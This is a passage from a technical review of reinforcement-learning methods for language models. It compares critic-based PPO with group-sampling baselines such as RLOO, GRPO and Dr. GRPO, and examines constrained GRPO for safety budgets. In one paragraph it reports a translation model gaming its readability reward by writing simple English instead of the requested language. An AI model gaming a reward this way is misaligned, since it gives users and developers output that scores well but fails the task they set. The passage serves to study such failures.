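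The warning itself had almost no effect on the multiplier $\mu$. It never contributed more than 0.005 to the multiplier update, while the gap between the measured cost and the budget was typically about 15. Removing the warning from the recorded updates changed $\mu$ by less than 0.0004 in every run.

Tetteh and Fleming then used a racing task to test whether CLIP's scores rose before collisions. They compared the scores at steps shortly before a collision with those at other steps, using windows of 1 to 40 steps. If the scores gave a useful warning, they would be higher before the collision in more than half of the comparisons. In all 96 tests, they were higher in between 15% and 50% of comparisons, so they tended to be lower before a collision. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 51% to 61%. Tetteh and Fleming did not run this test in MetaDrive, so the scores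 might still give a warning there.

They also point out that averaging the score over 20,000 steps would discard the timing of even a perfect warning. A warning helps the critic only if it enters the cost at each step. One way is to add each change in the warning score to that step's cost and subtract the total from the final cost, as in return redistribution. The episode's total cost stays the same, so the same budget still applies. For text, the warning could come from a classifier that scores unfinished answers. It would have to pass the same test, with scores that rise before the harmful words appear.

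## Replacing the critic with comparisons between sampled answers

In the memory estimate above, the reward and cost critics took up 224 of the 378 GB. Methods without critics save that memory by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their scores. The average score estimates the prompt's value, so it can serve as the baseline. These methods don't provide value predictions for unfinished answers and they need more sampling. Researchers disagree about when the memory saving is worth these drawbacks.

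### Leaving out an answer's own score

Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. The simplest baseline is the group's mean, 0.5. The earlier proof for baselines does not cover this one, because the mean includes each answer's own score and so depends on the action.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the mean of the others. For $k$ independent answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ to a prompt $x$, with scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$, it estimates the gradient as

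$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-b_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

The baseline $b_i$ depends only on the other answers, so it is independent of $y_i$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[b_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big]=0.$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased. If the baseline is instead the mean score of all $k$ answers, it includes each answer's own score, which cancels $1/k$ of the gradient on average and leaves $(1-1/k)\nabla J$. With four answers, the average update is a quarter too small but has the right direction.

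Small groups make the baseline noisy. If the scores for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the RLOO advantage with $k$ answers has variance $\sigma^2\big(1+\tfrac{1}{k-1}\big)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ under an exact baseline. The variance is twice as large with two answers and one seventh larger with eight.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied RLOO to language models and argued that these models hardly need a critic to reduce noise in the gradient. Pretraining has already concentrated the policy's probability on a few plausible tokens, so the gradient is less noisy than in robot control. In their tests on dialogue and summarisation, PPO's reward fell as they lowered $\lambda$, and clipping affected less than 5% of the loss. A plain policy gradient beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, and RLOO also beat PPO on every dataset and model. The answers were short,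 so these tests are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

### A greedy answer or the whole group

ReMax, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, needs only one extra answer. The model writes a greedy answer $\hat y$ by choosing the most probable token at every step, and the advantage of a sampled answer is

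$$A=R(x,y)-R(x,\hat y).$$

The greedy answer does not depend on the sampled one, so this baseline is unbiased too. It works best when the policy is confident. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time and the greedy answer is correct, the mean squared advantage is 0.10, compared with 0.09 for an exact baseline. If the model solves it half the time, the figures are 0.50 and 0.25.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which uses the whole group's mean and also divides by its standard deviation:

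$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$, and the policy then maximises PPO's clipped objective, averaged first over the tokens of each answer and then over the $G$ answers:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big).$$

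GRPO subtracts the KL penalty from this objective instead of from the reward. Lambert considers that and the clipping the main practical differences from RLOO. For the four answers above, the methods give these advantages:

| Method | Baseline | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1/3 for correct answers, 2/3 for wrong ones | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| ReMax, greedy answer correct | 1 | 0 | −1 |
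| ReMax, greedy answer wrong | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| GRPO | 0.5, then division by 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

*DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic partly to save memory and partly because an accurate value for each earlier token is hard to learn when only the last token gets a score. With 64 sampled answers per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### Equal credit and uniform groups

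If the chatbot answers "Mix the bleach with ammonia", GRPO gives all five words the same negative advantage. This is like PPO at $\lambda=1$ with a critic that keeps its prediction for the prompt throughout the answer, and it adds the same kind of noise.

A group whose answers all have the same score contributes nothing, because every advantage is zero. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers score the same is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight answers, this is under 1% at $p=0.5$ and 43% at $p=0.9$. If the score instead marks whether an answer is harmful, and 1% of answers are, then 92% of groups of eight contain none.

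DAPO, a training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in 2025, discards uniform groups and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. This "dynamic sampling" makes the update larger and less noisy without changing its average direction, since the discarded groups would have added zero. It also requires more sampling. If every prompt had $p=0.9$, filling a batch with mixed groups of eight would take about 1.8 times as many answers as keeping every group.

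### Two divisions that change the objective

With scores of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest at $p=0.5$, so dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. When seven of the eight answers in a group are correct, GRPO's advantages are +0.38 for the correct answers and −2.65 for the wrong one, compared with +0.125 and −0.875 without the division.

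For large groups, GRPO's average gradient for a prompt is $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that prompt. This is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so GRPO maximises the average of that function over prompts, not the average success rate. It gives extra weight to hard problems, which a developer may want, but gives just as much to problems the model has almost mastered. The possible difference in weight also grows with group size. A prompt with one correct answer gets 1.5 times the weight of an evenly split prompt when the group has eight answers, and four times the weight when it has 64.

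Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cause worse problems when scores are graded. Scores of 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 1, 0 and 0, even though the 0.01 gap may only be noise in the reward model. In their control tasks, Wei and colleagues saw standard deviations that differed by orders of magnitude between groups, so they focused on a version without the division for those tasks.

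GRPO also divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. This may explain some of the growth in answer length that researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. The paper found the same division in many open-source implementations of PPO, which uses a critic, so this bias is not a reason to prefer a critic.

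The corrected method, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. For the four answers above, its advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which is RLOO's result multiplied by 3/4. Later experiments support dropping the division by length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that dividing by length made training unstable on a base model whose answers to the same prompt varied widely in length. That model's wrong answers also tended to be longer. Training was stable on a similar-sized model whose answers varied less in length.

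However, counting every token equally does not keep answers short. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, used such a loss early in training and found that answers kept getting longer, even for simple questions the model already solved on its first attempt.

### One answer per prompt

A running average of rewards can serve as the baseline without a group of sampled answers. The simplest version uses the mean of all past rewards for every prompt. This adds almost no computation, but it doesn't account for differences in difficulty between prompts. If the model solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, a baseline of 0.5 gives a mean squared advantage of 0.25, compared with 0.09 when each prompt has its own baseline.

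A separate average for each prompt fixes this but goes out of date as the policy improves. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested an average of the last eight rewards for each prompt. The model ended at 79.8% on the AIME 2025 exam, about where it had started (80.4%), while their method with a critic reached 97.3%. When they changed the preferred style during training on a writing task, a running average of the last 128 rewards also took longer to recover than the critic.

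SPPO, whose critic makes a single prediction $V(x)$ per prompt, treats the whole answer as one action. It trains the critic with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions,

$$-R\log V(x)-(1-R)\log\big(1-V(x)\big).$$

Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO succeeds because, like SPPO, it effectively treats an answer as one action, and that a learned value can replace its repeated sampling. In the maths tests described earlier, SPPO's lead over GRPO, ReMax and RLOO was smaller than its lead over PPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO with eight answers per prompt by 1.0 point, ReMax by 1.3 and RLOO by 1.9. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by 0.7 points. Gaps this small could be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The difference in speed is more convincing. SPPO matched GRPO's best score 5.9 times as fast, because it sampled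 one answer per prompt where GRPO sampled eight.

The critic can also be smaller than the policy. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic trained the 7-billion-parameter policy to a slightly higher average score than the full-sized critic did, and cut memory use by 12.8%. However, the full-sized critic's estimates were not extreme enough, at around 0.5 for problems the policy almost never solved and 0.8 for those it almost always solved. Such errors make the gradient noisier but don't bias it.

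### Estimating a value from fresh continuations

The sampled continuations of VinePPO, mentioned earlier, restore credit within the answer without a critic. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, split each solution into reasoning steps and sampled $K$ continuations, with scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$, from the start of each step:

$$\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k.$$

A step's advantage is the change in $\hat V$ from the start of the step to its end, and every token in the step shares that advantage. The continuations are used only to estimate values, not to train the policy.

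When the scores are 0 or 1, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. At $p=0.5$ and the usual $K=9$, that is 0.17, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24. Most steps change the chance of success by much less, so their individual advantage estimates are mostly noise. Unlike a critic's systematic errors, this noise averages out over many solutions. Accuracy rose as Kazemnejad and colleagues increased $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9.

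In the VinePPO paper, PPO's critic barely beat a random baseline when it had to pick the best of five possible next steps, even though its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally look healthy. The critic's errors grew towards the end of a solution, where the text was less familiar. VinePPO's errors shrank there, because the outcome was nearly settled and the sampled continuations mostly reached the same result.

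Each VinePPO training step took up to twice as long as a PPO step with a 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 times faster overall with the larger model and 3.0 times faster with the smaller one, because it needed far fewer steps. The problems were school and competition maths with fairly short solutions. Longer answers have more steps to evaluate and longer continuations to generate. The method also has to restart from the middle of a run. For text, the program feeds the unfinished answer back in, but an agent that has edited files or sent a message would need a saved copy of its whole environment.

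### When a critic is worth its cost

The argument against critics is that they take a lot of memory, are hard to train and introduce bias. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) cites the critic's size as a reason for choosing GRPO. The argument for keeping them is that they get more information out of each answer, which matters when answers take a lot of compute to generate.

Wei and colleagues' comparison shows how both can be right. A larger batch averages out noise but leaves bias unchanged. They measure an update by the cosine of its angle to the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match. With $B$ answers per update, the expected cosine is about

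$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $c$ is the cosine that unlimited data would give and $\nu$ measures the noise. Suppose a critic-based method has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=200$, and a group-based one has $c=1$ and $\nu=1{,}000$. With 100 answers per update, the critic gives a better direction (0.46 against 0.30). With 10,000, the group does (0.79 against 0.95). They are equal at about 1,200. When Wei and colleagues measured these quantities in a simulated running task, the formula predicted the cosines at other batch sizes with a median error of 0.003.

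Two other 2026 papers compared the approaches using equal numbers of answers. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use tools through two commercial-style programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Their PPO runs used 256 tasks with one attempt each, and their GRPO runs used 32 tasks with eight attempts each. Hou and colleagues compared 128 single attempts with 16 groups of eight attempts.

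| Comparison | Task | Answers per update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Maths, one reply | 4 and 16 | Best critic version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points |
| Wei and colleagues | Maths, one reply | 1,024 and 4,096 | GRPO level or ahead |
| Wei and colleagues | Terminal agent, up to 64 turns | 128 and 512 | Critic ahead by up to 5.9 points |
| Wei and colleagues | Terminal agent, up to 64 turns | 2,048 | Within 0.6 points |
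| Song and colleagues | Office and coding agents | 256 | Broadly comparable |
| Hou and colleagues | Maths with Python | 128 | Critic ahead by 3.8 to 4.3 points |
| Hou and colleagues | Software repair agent | 128 | Critic ahead by 2.8 points |

Most of these results fit the theory, but the studies used different critics. Wei and colleagues gave their critics a reference solution or the grading tests, which the policy did not have, so an ordinary critic may do less well. Their terminal results also come from only one training run per setting. Song and colleagues used $\lambda=1$, so their critic supplied only a baseline, which may be why it gained so little at 256 answers.

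Hou and colleagues' critic needed careful training. They updated it twice for every policy update and froze its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. With only one critic update per policy update, the model's score on BeyondAIME, a harder maths test, fell from 74.8 to 69.8, below GRPO's 70.8. When they trained all the critic's layers, the model's AIME score fell from 97.3 to 90.6, below GRPO's 93.5. Their stricter clipping rule had already raised GRPO's AIME score from 84.2 to 93.5, a larger gain than they got from replacing the group comparison with a critic.

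Longer tasks tend to favour a critic, because a single score has to cover more actions. In a pendulum task with 5 actions per episode, GRPO needed 4 answers per update to overtake a PPO version that relied heavily on its critic. It needed 256 with 25 actions and 65,536 with 200. But longer tasks also make values harder to learn, as PPO's failures on long reasoning showed, so the benefit depends on how well the critic learns them.

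Tool calls also create a timing problem. Fast training systems update the policy as soon as answers arrive, but a group can't be used until its slowest answer finishes, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime. If one run in ten is very slow, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one slow run. Hou and colleagues give this delay as a main reason for using single attempts. Groups are impossible when the environment allows only one attempt, as with feedback from a live user.

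In many of the remaining cases, whether to use a critic depends on the resources needed to sample answers. For terminal agents, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 answers for every method, GRPO matched PPO and used 18% to 29% less computing time. Those figures exclude the processors that run the agents' tools, and paid tools or human graders would make each attempt more expensive. A critic is hard to justify when answers are short, a program can mark them, and each update uses a thousand or more.

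Wei and colleagues report that most open-source projects abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, did well in 2025. Hou and colleagues' method, which uses a critic, was later used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, for work as an agent, but they published no comparison with GRPO at that size. *SAPO* (2026) tries to avoid needing either a group of sampled answers or a second network by having one model produce both the next token and the value estimates.

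## Enforcing several constraints with group comparisons

A group of sampled answers can replace the cost critics as well as the reward critic. The program scores every answer for its reward and for each cost, and uses the group's average for each score as the baseline. In the earlier memory estimate, the four critics took up 448 GB of the 630 GB needed for a policy with three constraints. The program still has to combine each answer's scores into a single advantage. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the result depends on whether the program adds the scores before or after dividing.

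### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues introduced Constrained GRPO in 2026. It gives GRPO an adaptive multiplier for each constraint. Every cost $C_k$ is an indicator, so each budget $d_k$ is the highest acceptable rate of violations. The reward and the $K$ costs have weights that add up to 1:

$$\mu_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}},\qquad j\in\{R,1,\dots,K\}.$$

Training raises $z_k$ while rule $k$'s violation rate is above its budget and lowers it while the rate is below. The ordinary multiplier from the earlier sections equals $\mu_k/\mu_R$. For example, weights of 0.2 on the reward and 0.8 on a cost correspond to a multiplier of 4.

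This softmax limits the size of the updates, as Stooke and colleagues' division by $1+\sum_i\mu_i$ does, but it also means that raising one weight lowers the others. If no policy can meet one of the budgets, that constraint's $z$ keeps rising. In a problem with three constraints, once that $z$ is 5 above the other three values (the reward's and the other two constraints'), the infeasible constraint has 98% of the weight, and the reward and the other two constraints have 0.7% each. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that a single infeasible constraint can halt progress on the rest.

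### Normalising before or after adding

One option is to combine the rewards first and normalise the sum:

$$S=\mu_R R-\sum_k\mu_k C_k,\qquad A=\frac{S-\bar S}{\sigma_S}.$$

The alternative is to normalise each signal within the group and then combine the resulting advantages:

$$A=\mu_R\,\frac{R-\bar R}{\sigma_R}-\sum_k\mu_k\,\frac{C_k-\bar C_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose a chatbot gives four answers to a question about cleaning. The first two are useful, but the first is also harmful. The other two are useless and harmless. The table shows each answer's advantage with equal weights and with weights of 0.2 on the reward and 0.8 on the cost.

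| Answer | Reward | Cost | Combined rewards, 0.5 and 0.5 | Combined advantages, 0.5 and 0.5 | Combined rewards, 0.2 and 0.8 | Combined advantages, 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.37 | −1.67 | −1.19 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

With equal weights, the harmful answer's combined reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as for the two useless answers, so all three get the same advantage. Combining the advantages instead puts the harmful answer last. Violations are rarer than successes in this group (one in four against two in four), so their standard deviation is smaller, and dividing by it makes the penalty larger.

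### The effective weight

To compare the two methods, write $\hat R=(R-\bar R)/\sigma_R$ and $\hat C_k=(C_k-\bar C_k)/\sigma_k$ for the normalised signals. Then $R-\bar R=\sigma_R\hat R$, and likewise for the costs. Substituting these into the first formula gives

$$A=\frac{\mu_R\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,\hat R-\sum_k\frac{\mu_k\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\,\hat C_k.$$

The effective weight of cost $k$ is therefore $\mu_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$. With combined advantages, it is just $\mu_k$. The denominator depends on every multiplier and on how the signals vary together. For a single cost,

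$$\sigma_S^2=\mu_R^2\sigma_R^2+\mu_C^2\sigma_C^2-2\mu_R\mu_C\operatorname{Cov}(R,C).$$

In the example, $\sigma_R=0.5$ and $\sigma_C=0.433$. Equal weights give $\sigma_S=0.217$ and effective weights of 1.15 for the reward and 1.00 for the cost. Changing the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 gives $\sigma_S=0.3$ and effective weights of 0.33 and 1.15. This change raises the cost's weight by 60% but its effective weight by only 15%.

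Girgis and colleagues object that changing one multiplier in this way also changes the emphasis on every other signal. Within a single group, however, $\sigma_S$ divides all the terms equally, so the balance between two costs does not depend on the multiplier of a third. The distortion arises between groups, because each group has its own $\sigma_S$. If all the answers in a group are equally useful and only the cost varies, then $\sigma_S=\mu_C\sigma_C$ and the cost's effective weight is exactly 1, even if $\mu_C$ is 0.001. In a group with no violations, the reward's effective weight is also 1, however small $\mu_R$ has become. The multipliers affect the balance only in groups where both signals vary.

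*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) describes a case where the multiplier has no effect. Han trained a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to decline harmful requests. For a harmful request, the reward was $1-p$, where $p$ is a scorer's estimate of the probability that the answer gives harmful help. Subtracting a penalty of $\mu p$ leaves $1-(1+\mu)p$, and normalising within the group cancels the factor $1+\mu$. In three runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model still gave harmful answers to 10.2% of held-out adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO with no budget.

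### MO-GRPO and GDPO

Separate normalisation first appeared in methods with fixed weights and no budgets. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) was designed to stop one reward from dominating the others. The researchers proved that for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and GRPO's advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ and $\sigma_S$ is that of the summed reward. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 therefore have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately and adds the results with equal weights, which makes both correlations 0.71.

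One experiment trained small models to translate English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more, so GRPO mostly optimised those. When asked for Japanese, a Llama model learned to write simple English instead, which the readability formula rated highly. When the target was Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

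Two further tests show that per-group normalisation is not the only remedy. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's rate fell to 1.2% and MO-GRPO's to 0.6%. With the penalty, GRPO's translations beat the untrained model's in 71.5% of comparisons judged by a language model, and MO-GRPO's did so in 74.0%. In the second test, they measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and normalised with those fixed values. This also prevented the failure, though MO-GRPO did slightly better. They warn that these statistics differ between datasets, so using fixed values can make learning unstable.

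Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, address a different problem. Suppose GRPO compares two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 1. If one answer earns neither, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results with fixed weights and then normalises the sum over the whole batch. In this example, an answer that earns both rewards gets 1.41 before the final step. The batch normalisation keeps the update size steady as the number of rewards grows, and training occasionally failed to converge without it.

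| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 1.5B | Average accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calls, 1.5B | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths, 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME maths, 1.5B | Answers over 4,000 tokens | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths, 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME maths, 7B | Answers over 4,000 tokens | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. On the AIME problems, both methods made answers much shorter without improving accuracy. Before this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8%, and 91.5% of its answers were over the limit.

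Adjusting GDPO's weights was a poor way to set priorities. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Staying under the length limit was much easier than solving the problems, so the model learned it first at almost any weight. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, with 12.3% of its answers over the limit.

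Other teams have had mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a log of practical training runs, covers four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a single reward that counted secondary goals only when the answer was correct. The log attributes the first failure to the correctness signal being diluted across five rewards. One of the other runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the log is weak evidence against GDPO.

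Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, replaced GDPO's fixed weights with adaptive ones while training a model to judge other models' answers. Their model learned the required format within about 50 steps, after which every answer in a group earned nearly the same format reward and normalisation left no signal. Each reward in their method has a target score. If the batch average is $\delta$ below the target, the weight $w$ becomes

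$$w\,\big(1+(1-\beta)\,\alpha\,\delta\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets how slowly the weights adapt and $\alpha$ how strongly they respond. Apart from upper and lower limits on $w$, this is almost the update that Safe RLHF applies to its multiplier. The lower limit makes an important difference, though. A multiplier can fall to zero once the policy is within budget, while Qian and colleagues keep rewarding further improvement after a target is met. Adaptive weights outperformed fixed ones in their tests.

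### Three tests of Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two ways of combining signals in a grid world. An agent had to reach a random goal on a 10 × 10 grid where a fifth of the tiles were lava. Its battery lost 5% of its charge at every step, and the agent could stop to recharge. The two costs were stepping on lava and letting the charge fall below 10%. Each update used eight groups of eight episodes, and training ran for 8,000 updates with five random seeds.

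In a run with limits of 1% for lava and 10% for low battery, the agent trained with combined advantages kept both rates near their limits and reached the goal more often than with combined rewards. Combined rewards pushed both rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, although the multipliers were small. In a test with fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to make the agent avoid lava almost entirely under combined rewards, whereas under combined advantages its behaviour changed gradually as the weight increased. Combined rewards may have had this effect because the agent earned a reward only at the goal. In many early groups every episode probably scored zero, which gave the costs full effective weight whatever their multipliers.

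The second test used NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded scenes. A model with 3 billion parameters generated a four-second path for the car from each scene. After supervised training, the model went through reinforcement learning on about 11,000 scenes, with 16 paths per group. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in at least 99% of cases. The reward covered progress, comfort, lane keeping and distance from danger.

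The benchmark's score is between 0 and 1, and is zero for any scene where the car breaks one of the main rules. Stage 1 uses real scenes, while Stage 2 uses synthetic ones that start the car in a bad position, so it has to correct its course. The last three columns are for Stage 1.

| Method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
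| Supervised training only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined rewards | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined advantages | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

Combining advantages helped in both stages, but much more in Stage 2. With combined rewards, the weight on staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model never reached 99% on that constraint and kept improving its progress, the reverse of what happened in the grid world. In groups where every path stayed on the road, progress probably had close to full effect despite its tiny weight. With combined advantages, the multipliers changed the car's behaviour as intended. When collisions increased after about 2,500 steps, the weight moved from the drivable area to collisions.

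Constrained GRPO scored higher than PPO-Lagrangian in Stage 1, but PPO-Lagrangian caused at-fault collisions in fewer Stage 1 scenes (1.4%, against 4.3%) and scored higher in Stage 2. Constrained GRPO did better on real scenes because it stayed on the road more often and made more progress. It missed all three 99% targets there, although it came within 0.1 points of the one for driving direction. The results have no error bars, so the 0.02 gap in Stage 2 could be chance.

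PPO-Lagrangian's critic also used $\lambda=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.99$. With these settings, a token a hundred positions before the end receives about 0.2% of the final score's weight. The section on terminal rewards describes this fading. Better settings might have widened PPO-Lagrangian's lead on collisions.

The third test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model was rewarded for short answers, with correctness as a constraint. The required rate of correct answers was 75%, 90% or 95%, depending on the size of the model. Two more constraints required the right format and a whole-number answer 99% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers on test problems.

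| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Average length at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required rate | 75% | 90% | 95% | |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 tokens |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, combined rewards | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 tokens |
| Constrained GRPO, combined advantages | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 tokens |

At 7 billion parameters, Constrained GRPO nearly matched PPO-Lagrangian while giving shorter answers and using no critic. GDPO's answers were about half as long as Constrained GRPO's, but about twice as many were wrong. No method reached the required rate on test problems. Girgis and colleagues report that training met all the limits and describe the difference as a small shift, but for their own method it was between 4 and 10 points.

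In *GPAgentBench-2K*, a separate team (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried Constrained GRPO on a harder problem, a simulated general practice built from 2,428 real patient records. The agent questions and examines each patient, orders tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. Both missed and unnecessary referrals count as safety failures, and existing models that made fewer of one error tended to make more of the other. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3%, but failed to treat 71.8% of the patients it should have managed itself. Constrained GRPO did better than unconstrained training, although Chen and colleagues judge the result far from clinically acceptable.

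### What separate normalisation changes

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that combining normalised advantages no longer follows the gradient of the original Lagrangian. Dividing each signal by its own standard deviation removes information about how much that signal varies between responses to a given prompt.

Suppose the robot makes half its trips through a long hall, where going fast earns 6 extra points, and half through a short one, where it earns 2. Each fast trip has a cost of 1, and the budget is an average cost of 0.2 per trip. The best policy goes fast on 40% of trips through the long hall and never in the short one, for an average gain of 1.2 points. Within each hall, however, reward and cost rise together, so their normalised values are identical. The advantage of going fast is then proportional to $\mu_R-\mu_C$ in both halls, regardless of how many points it earns. If the robot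 starts with the same probability of going fast in each hall, it ends up going fast on about 20% of trips through each, for an average gain of 0.8 points.

The average cost still meets the budget, because the multiplier update uses the real violation rate. But the robot loses a third of the available gain because it uses its budget in the wrong place. Combining the rewards avoids this error, since any ordinary multiplier between 2 and 6 makes going fast worthwhile only in the long hall.

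*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that answers with equal weighted sums can have different advantages when the terms are normalised separately. *BalCapRL* presents this as a benefit because separate normalisation keeps more detail about each answer. For a constrained problem I would count it as a distortion, because two answers with the same weighted sum are equally good under the Lagrangian.

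A program can also leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, and use $S-\bar S$ as the advantage. This follows the Lagrangian's gradient, except that including each answer in its own baseline shrinks it slightly. But it brings back the problem of scale. When Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without the division on the tool-calling task, the model never learned the required format (0% correct). The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. The weights on these rewards were fixed, whereas an adaptive multiplier on the format would have kept rising.

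Han compared the two approaches using adaptive multipliers and a corrected scorer. Over three seeds, harm on held-out prompts fell to 4.8% with combined advantages and 6.1% without division. The version without division moved less than half as far from the starting model in KL divergence. Its updates may have been smaller, in which case longer training could close some of the gap.

The fixed scales that Ichihara and colleagues tried may be a compromise. Dividing a cost by a constant changes only the units of its multiplier, so the constrained problem stays the same. In the two halls, a single scale for all trips would preserve the difference between 6 and 2. Nobody has yet compared fixed scaling with Constrained GRPO on the same task.

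### Rare violations in small groups

Separate normalisation also magnifies rare violations. If one answer in a group of $G$ breaks a rule, the group's mean cost is $1/G$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the violating answer's normalised cost is

$$\frac{1-1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}.$$

This is 2.6 in a group of eight and 7.9 in a group of 64. Without the division, it would be below 1 in both groups. Extra weight on rare harm may be useful, but a false alarm gets the same weight. Graded costs are even riskier because normalisation magnifies tiny differences between harmless answers, as it does with graded rewards.

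When violations are rare, most groups contain none to magnify. At a violation rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight include one, so about five groups in a batch of 64 would have any cost signal. Raising the cost's weight strengthens the penalty in those five groups but weakens the reward in all 64.

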